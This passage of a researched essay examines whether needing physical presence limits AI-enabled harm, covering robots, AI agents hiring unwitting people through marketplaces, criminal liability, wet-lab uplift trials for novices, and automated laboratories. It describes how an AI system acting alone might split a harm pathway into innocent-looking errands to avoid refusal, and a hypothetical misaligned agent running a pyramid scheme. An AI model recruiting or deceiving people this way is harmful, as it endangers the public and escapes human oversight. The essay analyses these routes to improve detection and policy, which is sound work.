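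The two thresholds could be years apart. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, predicts that even after engineers develop a perfect humanoid robot, factories will need years to produce millions. It reports that the world's stock of robots of all kinds last took six years to double, and it expects a period in which AI directs human workers before machines replace them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number matters long before it reaches zero, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough to keep the systems running.

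However, a single capable robot won't necessarily be the first machine to take over each step, because it may have to work in a place that nobody has prepared for it, and it has to get there. An AI system acting alone that ordered a humanoid would probably need a person to sign for the crate, unpack the robot and charge it. It could avoid this by taking over a robot already in the right place. A malicious user could unpack the robot without help, and would want it mainly for its skill or to stay away from the scene.

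Häon and Stocking themselves say that, for now, a leading AI system could "certainly" get people to act more easily than it could control a robot to do the same thing.

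## The case that people can simply be hired or deceived

A third view, independent of the dispute between Cotra and Lee, is that AI systems' lack of bodies is a real but weak barrier, because people do physical work for hire every day. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, makes this case in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. He says earlier work assumed that AI agents could not do physical tasks, or would have to wait for advanced robots. He thinks fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes through the people they hire. An agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance site can use its workers' senses as well as their hands, so it could ask a courier whether a meal smells bad before sending it on.

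In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar compare this to the trade in solving CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that many websites use because they are meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Businesses began selling answers from paid human solvers, sometimes for as little as a dollar per thousand, and the puzzles became a minor expense for anyone running software against a website. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, sells physical action much as those businesses sold human perception, through an interface that a program can use.

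Hiring someone to run an errand is similar to hiring someone to solve a CAPTCHA, but the results are less comparable. CAPTCHAs are much alike, and the website shows at once whether an answer is right. Errands across a city vary more, and the hirer gets no such immediate check. Mehta and Deshkumar regard the wider range of tasks as an added danger, because a hired person also brings judgement, mobility and a legal identity. But that judgement may also lead the person to question the job.

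### The argument from dividing the work

The argument is that an AI system, or a person using one, can divide a harm pathway into tasks that each look ordinary and hire others to do them. No intermediary needs to know the purpose, so none has a reason to refuse. In a blog post, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, Krook goes as far as saying that an agent could commit a major crime this way "without any human intervention points".

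Installing a server fits the argument well. The driver, the person who signs and the person who connects the cables would each do the same work for an honest client, and even someone who watched all three would see nothing odd.

Krook's own example supports his argument less well. Thieves used a crane to break into the Louvre. The company that supplied it did not know what it was for, and was so plainly innocent that it later made advertisements about the theft. But the thieves still had to go in themselves, so hiring covered one step of the pathway and left the most incriminating one to people who knew what they were doing.

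His strongest claim is true only if an unwitting person can do every physical-presence step. If nine steps are dull errands but the tenth reveals the purpose, somebody might still refuse the tenth. A malicious user could do that step in person, but an AI system acting alone would have to find somebody to do it. The claim is therefore harder to support when an AI acts alone, which is also when it most needs other people.

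### Testing each step

Some work is hard to divide. When a task ends with putting several parts together, the person who does it can see them all. Bench work is difficult for a different reason, because whoever does it must know what a correct result would be to judge whether they got one. That person might still not know what the result is for, but they know far more than a courier does.

Dividing the work can also hide the connection between two jobs without making either job innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a fraud in which one worker would open verified accounts and another would pose as their owner in professional dealings, neither knowing about the other. The second worker would not know the whole scheme but would know that the account was in someone else's name.

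The claim that each task looks ordinary has better support. Workers on RentAHuman see only the immediate instructions, so a request to phone a library and confirm its opening hours looks harmless whatever the answer will be used for. They also cannot tell whether a person or a program is hiring them, because the site labelled nearly every client as human, including clients that posted through software.

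Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged dozens of abusive listings, with one false alarm. But this does not test Krook's argument, which is about tasks that look entirely ordinary. The researchers decided which listings were abusive by reading them, then wrote rules that checked the same text, so they and their rules would both have missed an abusive task that looked ordinary.

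An agent can hire someone to carry a box far more easily than someone with a trade licence, an institution's laboratory account or permission to enter a particular building, because people with such authority are fewer and risk more by not asking questions. Hiring also takes money and an account, which Krook acknowledges a user must first give the agent, so an agent that hires someone usually has a person or a stolen identity behind it.

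Finally, somebody has to check the work. An agent without a body depends on what the worker reports or photographs. It can hire someone else to check, but that involves another person. Checking is harder when the worker does not know the job's purpose, because they cannot tell which mistakes matter. Explaining the job properly would improve the work but also give the worker more reason to be suspicious.

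After these tests, the argument remains strong for receiving deliveries and most transport, fairly strong for simple installation, and weakest for skilled bench work. The more skill a kind of step needs, the weaker the argument tends to be.

### Why criminals have not already done this

A reader who replied to Krook's post objected that hiring unwitting helpers would be just as useful to human criminals, who sometimes do it, yet it is "not a huge problem". The reader doubted that anyone could commit much crime without some of the hired people knowing, and asked for plans that would work.

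Two explanations fit this history. Criminals may have rarely divided their work because recruiting and coordinating strangers is slow. In that case, AI agents and marketplaces change a great deal, since an agent can write a hundred job descriptions at almost no cost. Or most serious crimes may contain a step that reveals the purpose, in which case cheap recruitment changes little. Krook offers no evidence to show which is right, and Mehta and Deshkumar's evidence is mainly about the cost of recruiting.

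An AI system could often recruit people who don't know its plans without setting out to deceive them. Another reader doubted this, thinking that the system would almost have to reason first about why it needed to deceive them, which a model from a law-abiding laboratory would be unlikely to do. But clients seldom tell a courier what a parcel is for, and couriers seldom ask, so an agent that hired people in the normal way would leave most of them uninformed.

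### Who is responsible when the worker did not know

Krook mainly discusses a legal puzzle. Suppose a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may have thought they were doing office chores. The agent made the criminal decisions, but nobody can prosecute it because it is not a legal person.

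Under the English law rule of innocent agency, a person who uses someone else as an unwitting tool to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press gives the example of a letter bomb delivered by an innocent postman. The postman commits no crime, and the sender is guilty as though no postman had been involved. A malicious user who acts through an AI agent and a hired courier is in much the same position as the sender. Prosecution becomes difficult when nobody behind the AI agent intended a crime.

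Krook considers five scenarios: a misaligned agent (one that departs from what its user wanted), a criminal user, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents. For each, he asks whether the user, agent, developer and worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is clearly yes, ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. He concludes that there is a clear need for reform.

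The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers are for the agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and a prosecution needs only one guilty person. The remaining gap covers cases where the workers did not know and the user either meant no crime or cannot be found. An untraceable user is mostly an investigative problem. Krook adds that the police might be tempted to blame the worker, the only human they could identify.

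A worker's legal risk depends on what they knew. Under *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, a helper must intend to assist and must know the facts that make the act criminal, but need not know every detail. The guidance cites a member of a terrorist organisation who guided a car to an attack and was liable even though he did not know what form the attack would take. Krook notes that a helper who deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty. The law therefore protects a worker who had no reason for suspicion, but offers less protection as the job gets stranger.

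Krook relies on a 1985 ruling to say that a criminal user is responsible for a larger crime by the agent if the user foresaw it as possible. But according to the guidance, the UK Supreme Court held in 2016 that this ruling was wrong and that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user whose agent went further than instructed may therefore be harder to convict of the larger crime than Krook suggests.

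Companies pose a similar problem. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, imagines a firm whose AI system writes to investors without anyone checking and learns that false statements sell better. Prosecutors might be unable to show that the firm knew about the false statements or was reckless about the risk of them. But the Commission adds that such gaps also exist outside AI and are not always a defect, because the law already holds no one responsible for many harms.

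Krook's puzzle concerns criminal law, and a user who escapes prosecution may still have to pay compensation. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the law of civil wrongs needs refinement for AI agents but not a fundamental overhaul. Compensation is a weak remedy for a catastrophe, however, because few users could pay for the damage.

### The answers Krook weighs

He rejects punishing the agent because a user could open a new chat and have a fresh copy commit the same crime. Punishing the whole model would penalise every copy that had done nothing wrong.

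For users, he considers a rule modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for what it does after escaping, even if the keeper was not careless. A user who released an agent known to be dangerous would be liable in the same way, but the rule would do little about an agent that had never misbehaved before. He also considers making it a crime to jailbreak a model, though this might catch researchers who jailbreak models for good reasons.

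Developers could be held strictly liable, without proof of intent or carelessness, as chemical manufacturers are for some kinds of pollution. Krook concedes that this may be difficult in practice, because jailbreaks persist despite years of research on preventing them.

He suggests that workers hired by an AI agent should have a duty to take reasonable care, which courts might develop as the risks become better known. His conclusion goes further and proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. One reader who replied to his post called strict criminal liability "always a bad idea". A practical objection is that punishing people for what they could not have noticed does not help them notice it, whereas a duty to ask simple questions might. Of all these proposals, the duty of care does most to change what happens at the physical step.

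### The human step as a place to detect harm

The qualities that make hired people useful to an AI system also make them a risk to it. They can refuse, go to the police, make a mistake, tell a friend or leave a record.

Not knowing the purpose removes only some of these possibilities. A courier who does not know what a parcel is for cannot refuse the job over its purpose, but can still remember the address and keep the messages. In Krook's scenario of the unidentified user, the worker's messages might be the only evidence of whether the agent was following instructions.

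Marketplaces also keep records. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted 20 tasks under three different names. They could link the tasks because the account's identifier stayed the same. Each worker saw one task, but anyone reading the site's data could see all 20. A task that looks ordinary alone may look different beside the others, so dividing a plan among workers hides it only until someone connects the tasks.

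Dividing the work among more people means each one learns less, but every added person brings more messages, payments and chances of error. Nobody has measured whether a plan split among 20 people is less likely to be discovered than one split among five.

A chance to detect harm helps little if nobody uses it, which weakens this reading. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation in the marketplace's first weeks, when even listings that openly asked for fraudulent accounts stayed up and attracted dozens of applicants. A record that surfaces after the harm helps convict someone and may prevent a second attempt, but it does not undo the first. Detection is most useful on a long pathway, where a report about an early errand could reach somebody able to stop the later ones.

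### Facts that would decide between the readings

The most important question is whether the pathways that analysts fear include a physical-presence step that nobody could do without understanding its purpose. Risk modellers could check each pathway step by step. If most pathways include such a step, an AI acting on its own needs a knowing accomplice, and the need for physical presence remains a serious barrier.

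Researchers could also use harmless but slightly odd errands to measure how many people refuse or report them, how soon they do so, and how well people work when they do not know what a task is for. A high rate of refusal or early reporting would support the view that the human step is a safeguard, while a low rate would support Krook's view.

Dividing the work among hired workers hides much less if marketplaces and payment firms compare the tasks that one client buys and workers have somewhere to report suspicions. Neither condition needs any advance in AI or robotics, and a government could require both.

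## Do novices fail at the bench for lack of skilled hands or good advice?

Bench work is the hardest physical-presence step for an AI system to pass to a hired stranger, because it often takes skill. It is also hard for a malicious user without that skill, and whether good advice from an AI model might help enough depends on why beginners fail. If their hands are untrained, a better model helps little, because they still have to practise. If they fail because they follow plans that could never work, each new model that makes fewer mistakes removes part of the obstacle.

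Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Most public studies of uplift in biology had asked people to write plans or find information, which AI models do well. Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. He then helped run a trial to test whether beginners can turn such knowledge into results at the bench.

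### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that catch dangerous requests switched off. Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot multiply by itself.

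Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of training in using AI models. They had to decide which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

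The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, against five of the 76 without it. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, with the single tasks rounded as in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
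|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive over several generations | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But leaving out the people who gave up can bias the comparison, and in a study that tests several tasks, one result below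 the threshold is not very surprising.

Five of the nine people who finished the core sequence had no AI, no teacher and no one to ask, and they finished in eight weeks using search engines and videos. This is some evidence against the argument from tacit knowledge, and Righetti thinks nobody should dismiss it. It doesn't show that they could have made a dangerous virus, because Active Site considers the one they made simpler to build than influenza, and the trial gave them equipment and materials that a lone beginner would have to obtain.

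### What nine completions can show

Nine successes are too few to say much about the ratio between the two groups' success rates. The P value for the core sequence was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would include at least four of the nine finishers about 76% of the time. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

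By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Active Site's trial had fewer than a third as many per group.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the more common successes at easy tasks could inform the estimate for hard ones. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the main results proved too sparse, so it deserves less trust than their preregistered tests. The results make a tripling of the success rate unlikely, but they are too uncertain to distinguish a useful effect from no effect.

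The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group also did better at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who gets far into a task counts as a success at every step on the way, so a few people who persisted can affect many of the figures. A model of how far each person progressed gives probabilities of 81 to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

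The results also show that assuming steps are independent can give badly wrong estimates. Multiplying each group's success rates for the three core tasks predicts that about 2% of participants with AI and 1.2% without would complete all three. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, so people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. Some of this comes from the study's design, because participants had to meet certain criteria before starting later tasks. The rest suggests that a small, able minority accounted for much of the success, and that the average beginner's chances are a poor guide to theirs.

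### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results in advance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group. Both were too high, and the forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual figure.

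If the true rates had matched those forecasts, a trial of this size would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting the gap. The result is therefore evidence against the large uplift that most forecasters expected from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a small uplift.

Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. The virologists were more optimistic about beginners than one might expect if laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Perhaps experienced people forget how much they once had to learn. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues call the differences noisy.

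Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and again estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found 25% of the AI group succeeding against 5% of the others, the median forecast would be 0.7%. That is only about double the initial 0.3%, despite the fivefold difference in success rates. The increase may be smaller partly because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which do not depend on what beginners can do.

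The forecasters expected little change soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had published a close study of why the AI group failed.

### YouTube, photographs and a red button

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a model has to describe, such as how fast a hand moves or what a healthy sample looks like. Olvera similarly compares bench work to plumbing, which people learn by watching. But anyone can play a video, so some know-how that is hard to write down still reaches people through a screen. Uplift is measured against the internet, which already has good teachers, and because both groups had YouTube, it could not create a difference between them.

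The AI group sent its models an average of 23 prompts a day. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio stresses that getting a synthesised answer is very different from hunting for the pieces yourself. The trial partly supports his point. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they chose the right materials about as often as people without it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

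Some of the difficulty may lie in how beginners use the models. Righetti points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to troubleshoot. He says such a trial measures the combination of the model's ability and the user's skill with it, so it may understate what a more practised user could achieve. But in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success.

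A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that AI helped. After second attempts, the paper reports four successes with AI and three without, but it describes only two successes in the control group, one at each attempt.

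The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers also found the video and audio distracting and went back to reading. The text-based o1 seemed to fix the button problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues also helped participants who got stuck, and concluded that the control group found the task too easy for the study to reveal much uplift. They recommend that later studies record how AI helps or hinders at each stage instead of aiming for statistical significance.

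### Plans that could not have worked

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (6 November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND used Active Site's records to read the AI group's conversations and reconstruct what each person had done. They looked closely at molecular cloning, the one task in which the AI group had done worse. Before touching any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. An AI model should help most with this step, because it takes analysis on a computer and no manual skill.

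In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. Rodriguez and colleagues checked their laboratory notebooks and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them. Only 12 of the 56 made the right product, so the other 44 had appeared to fail at the bench despite having a sound plan.

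That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, compared with 21% in the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable plan, so bad plans stopped more people in this task than poor hands-on work did.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues say, because the 31 might also have failed with a good plan. People who chose correctly may have been more careful. If all 31 had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the others, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. If all 31 had still failed, the number would have stayed at 12. Counting only the last attempt pushes the estimate down, because someone who spent weeks on the wrong pieces and switched at the end is recorded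 as having had a good plan, even if they had little time left to carry it out.

A wrong plan in a notebook also doesn't prove that an AI model suggested it. The transcripts do show frequent wrong advice, and Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But 82% of the internet-only group, who had no model, also failed at cloning. Beginners probably make bad choices on their own, and the 2025 models did not correct them.

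Cloning was also only one of the three core tasks. About 14 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, so perfect advice on cloning alone could not have raised the share who finished all three tasks above about 18%. To raise it further, AI would have to help with virus production too, and nobody has yet shown how much of the failure there was due to bad advice.

The reanalysis supports a more modest claim than the title of SecureBio's essay, *The Myth of the Tacit Knowledge Barrier*. Rodriguez and colleagues write that tacit knowledge "goes a long way toward making any biological protocol work". They claim that it was not the only barrier, so low uplift in 2025 is weak evidence of low uplift later.

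### Better answers to old questions

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. Torres had already said in the spring that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. If bad plans were the main obstacle in cloning, these improvements should matter a good deal.

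However, better advice on old transcripts doesn't establish that novices would do better in a new trial. Each answer in a live conversation changes what the user does and asks next, so we can't tell from an old transcript where a better answer would have led. A beginner also has to recognise good advice, trust it and carry it out, and the 17 people who failed with a workable plan show that this can't be taken for granted.

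Test scores suggest that people using an AI model can do much worse than the model does alone. Hindustan Times reports that virologists averaged 22% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and that beginners using AI models scored 28%. The latest models scored 55 to 61% with no human involved. The comparison is loose because the beginners may have used older models.

Newer models also still give poor advice on some matters. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked five AI agents what a laboratory should do next at 20 decision points taken from real drug discovery and genomics records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. This is a company's own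 small test, and it treated the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. It also tested research judgement, which is harder than choosing parts for a standard task.

Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial in 2026, but no results from a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appear to be public yet. Righetti says the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it ran. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

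A repeat trial's size matters as much as its date. With the same number of people and the same 6.6% baseline, it would have a good chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate but would more likely than not miss a doubling. Recording whether each person's plan could have worked, as Rodriguez and colleagues did afterwards, would help distinguish failures caused by bad advice from those caused by poor bench skills, even if few people finished.

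A repeat might also give AI a different role. Active Site's participants decided when to ask for help, so a model could not correct a mistake the user had not noticed. Lee's imagined workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI model's instructions exactly, which would let the model detect mistakes without being asked. Neither Active Site nor Los Alamos tested a setup like this with a recent model.

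### Whether beginners are the right people to study

Critics object that trials of beginners test the wrong group. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time beginners succeed with AI, trained people may have been using it to solve particular problems for years, so a trial of beginners would reveal the danger late. Past attackers often had training too. Aum Shinrikyo had its own specialists, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a researcher at an American army laboratory.

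The historian and biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the difficulty as a paradox, because a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when that help is wrong. The hints in the LabBench test suggest how much expertise might help, since a trained biologist could often supply the one sentence that corrects a model. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also expects people with advanced biology degrees to be more likely to get uplift.

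Beginners could pose more risk than experts because there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass death, that would be about 300 beginners and 0.2 experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to pose the same risk. Since an expert's chance of success can't exceed 100%, beginners would account for more of the expected successes if each had a better than one in 1,500 chance.

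Active Site's 5 or 6% covers only the three core tasks. A complete attack involves far more, so a beginner's real odds could well be below one in 1,500. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to want to cause harm, and that their attacks would be no worse. Neither assumption is safe, but the reply does show that ignoring beginners would be a mistake if AI could raise their chances even to a low level.

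Evidence on experts is thin and comes mostly from written plans. Anthropic found that people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone. But every plan contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether AI gives more help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are good at using AI.

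Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with beginners. Experts vary more in experience, since one may have three years of practice and another twenty, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Each expert could serve as their own control by doing two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without. Half would start with AI and half without, to balance out the benefit of practice.

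The right group to study also depends on who is behind the harm pathway. A malicious user might be a trained biologist, but an AI system acting alone would have to recruit someone for the bench work. It would find willing beginners far more easily than willing virologists, so trials of beginners are the closest evidence available for that case.

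## How much laboratory work still needs someone in the room?

Machines already do much bench work, so a malicious user without bench skills, or an AI system without a body, might send the work to an automated laboratory instead of finding a trained person. Whether this removes the need for people depends on what the machines can do and who has to build, stock and supervise them.

### What automation leaves to people

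Fixed automation, the oldest kind, repeats a sequence that engineers set up in advance. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) traces it to 1957, when Leonard Skeggs began selling a machine that let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour. By the 1990s, drug companies were testing hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. These machines work like an assembly line, so a stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop them. Ginkgo Bioworks claims in *What is an autonomous lab?* that many sit underused because they suit only one or two procedures. Ginkgo sells a more flexible alternative, but Kasat similarly writes in *Scientists Must Leverage, Not Compete with, AI Systems* that weeks of reprogramming can cancel out the time a robot saves.

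A cloud lab is a commercial laboratory whose automated instruments customers operate remotely. In a self-driving lab, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when, according to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, the designers of a "robot scientist" called Adam described their system. Adam generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with laboratory machines, and researchers later confirmed its conclusions by hand. A cloud lab can also be a self-driving lab if a customer connects software that chooses experiments to its instruments.

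| Kind of automation | Who chooses the experiments | What the machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Scientists | One procedure, many times over | Set up the machine, load it, clear jams, and do the rest of the bench work |
| Cloud lab | A remote customer | Any procedure that the provider's instruments support | Adapt the customer's procedure, load and repair the machines, decide whom to serve |
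| Self-driving lab | Software, within limits that people set | Repeated rounds of experiments and measurements | Choose the goal and the limits, build the laboratory, stock and repair it |

Automation can already do some work that beginners find hard. A second review, *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describes a 2022 system that grew mammalian cells for an extended period without contaminating them. Between 31 and 45% of the beginners in Active Site's trial failed at cell culture. The review also describes how, in 2021, a company's software sent instructions to robots in a government laboratory at another site, so the person or program in charge need not be in the building.

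### AutoDNA: nearly a week on one request

On 4 November 2026, *Nature* published a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team's work on AutoDNA, a system in which several AI agents plan experiments on DNA and operate the instruments. An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how AutoDNA divides the work.

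The user types a goal in ordinary language. One agent drafts a procedure while others search the scientific literature, check which reagents (the chemicals and biological ingredients an experiment uses up) are in stock, and write the code that controls the machines. Another agent schedules the instruments and checks the results. If they are poor, the software looks for a likely cause and revises the procedure. Robotic arms and automatic pipettes, which measure and transfer tiny volumes of liquid, carry samples between instruments.

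People had built this platform beforehand and connected the instruments so that a sample could travel between any two. The software also needed the instruments' technical documents, from which it made a short list of commands for each machine. When the researchers withheld these lists, the code-writing agent produced only a rough outline that no machine could run.

With the lists, the system handled some details nobody had mentioned. While preparing a diagnostic test, it added a step to close the tubes before heating them. It also caught a missing transfer in its own code that would have left later machines working on empty wells. The test results matched those people got by hand. When three users' requests overlapped and one needed a busy heater, the software rewrote the procedure for another machine that could do the same job.

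In the longest demonstration, the system encoded digital data as DNA sequences, made 78 strands, and read them to recover the data. The run took 162.9 hours, or almost seven days, and used 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps. Wu and colleagues say that the only manual work was refilling reagents. The software made the strands with a method it had worked out in earlier experiments.

According to 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026), the *Nature* version describes a longer run of 11,382 operations that recovered the data without error. 中村 lists slightly more work that people still do in an otherwise automated process. They restock disposable supplies as well as reagents, and they maintain the machines. A laboratory might run for a week without maintenance, but not for a year.

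If every step had to work the first time and failures were independent, a system would need to succeed at each step about 99.993% of the time to have an even chance of completing all 9,365 steps in the run. Error checks lower that requirement, and one successful run does not establish a success rate. Even so, the run suggests reliability far above the 80 to 90% that PAISI gives as typical for robot models in controlled tests. AutoDNA's instruments stay in known positions and handle identical tubes, much as robots in a car plant handle identical parts.

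A machine can run reliably and still make a poor product. In a test on one short sequence, AutoDNA added each letter of DNA successfully 97.7% of the time on average, comparable to what human experts had achieved with the same method. At that rate, only about 63% of strands 20 letters long would be complete, and about 10% of strands 100 letters long. This part of the system therefore suits short strands, a limit it shares with experts using the same method.

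### GPT-5 at Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston and gave it the goal of making a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the machinery of broken-up cells, so nobody has to keep cells alive. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so finding a good recipe takes many trials.

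Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed the mixtures, studied the results and proposed the next batch. Machines combined the ingredients on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, kept them warm and measured how much protein formed. Each machine sits on a cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), a Yellowstone Public Radio reporter compared the track to an oversized toy train set.

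In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, including 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the main series of six rounds. The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the best published recipe, at $698. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier benchmark, told Scientific American that "it's a pretty big deal" (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*).

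People did a lot of the work behind this figure. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that ran the machines, and GPT-5 could only fill in the recipe within limits they had set. They prepared the cell extract, loaded materials and removed used ones. When GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed some of them, and the typical variation fell from over 40% to 17%. They also found and bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that "need experienced operators".

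Even the 40% saving comes from a test that people did by hand. Cell-free mixtures usually make much more protein in tubes than on the robots' plates, probably because they get more oxygen there, so staff repeated the most promising recipes in the kind of tube that Jewett's group had used. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 on the 384-well plates, where the older recipe makes roughly 0.25. Another of GPT-5's recipes made 0.72 on plates, although that measurement varied widely.

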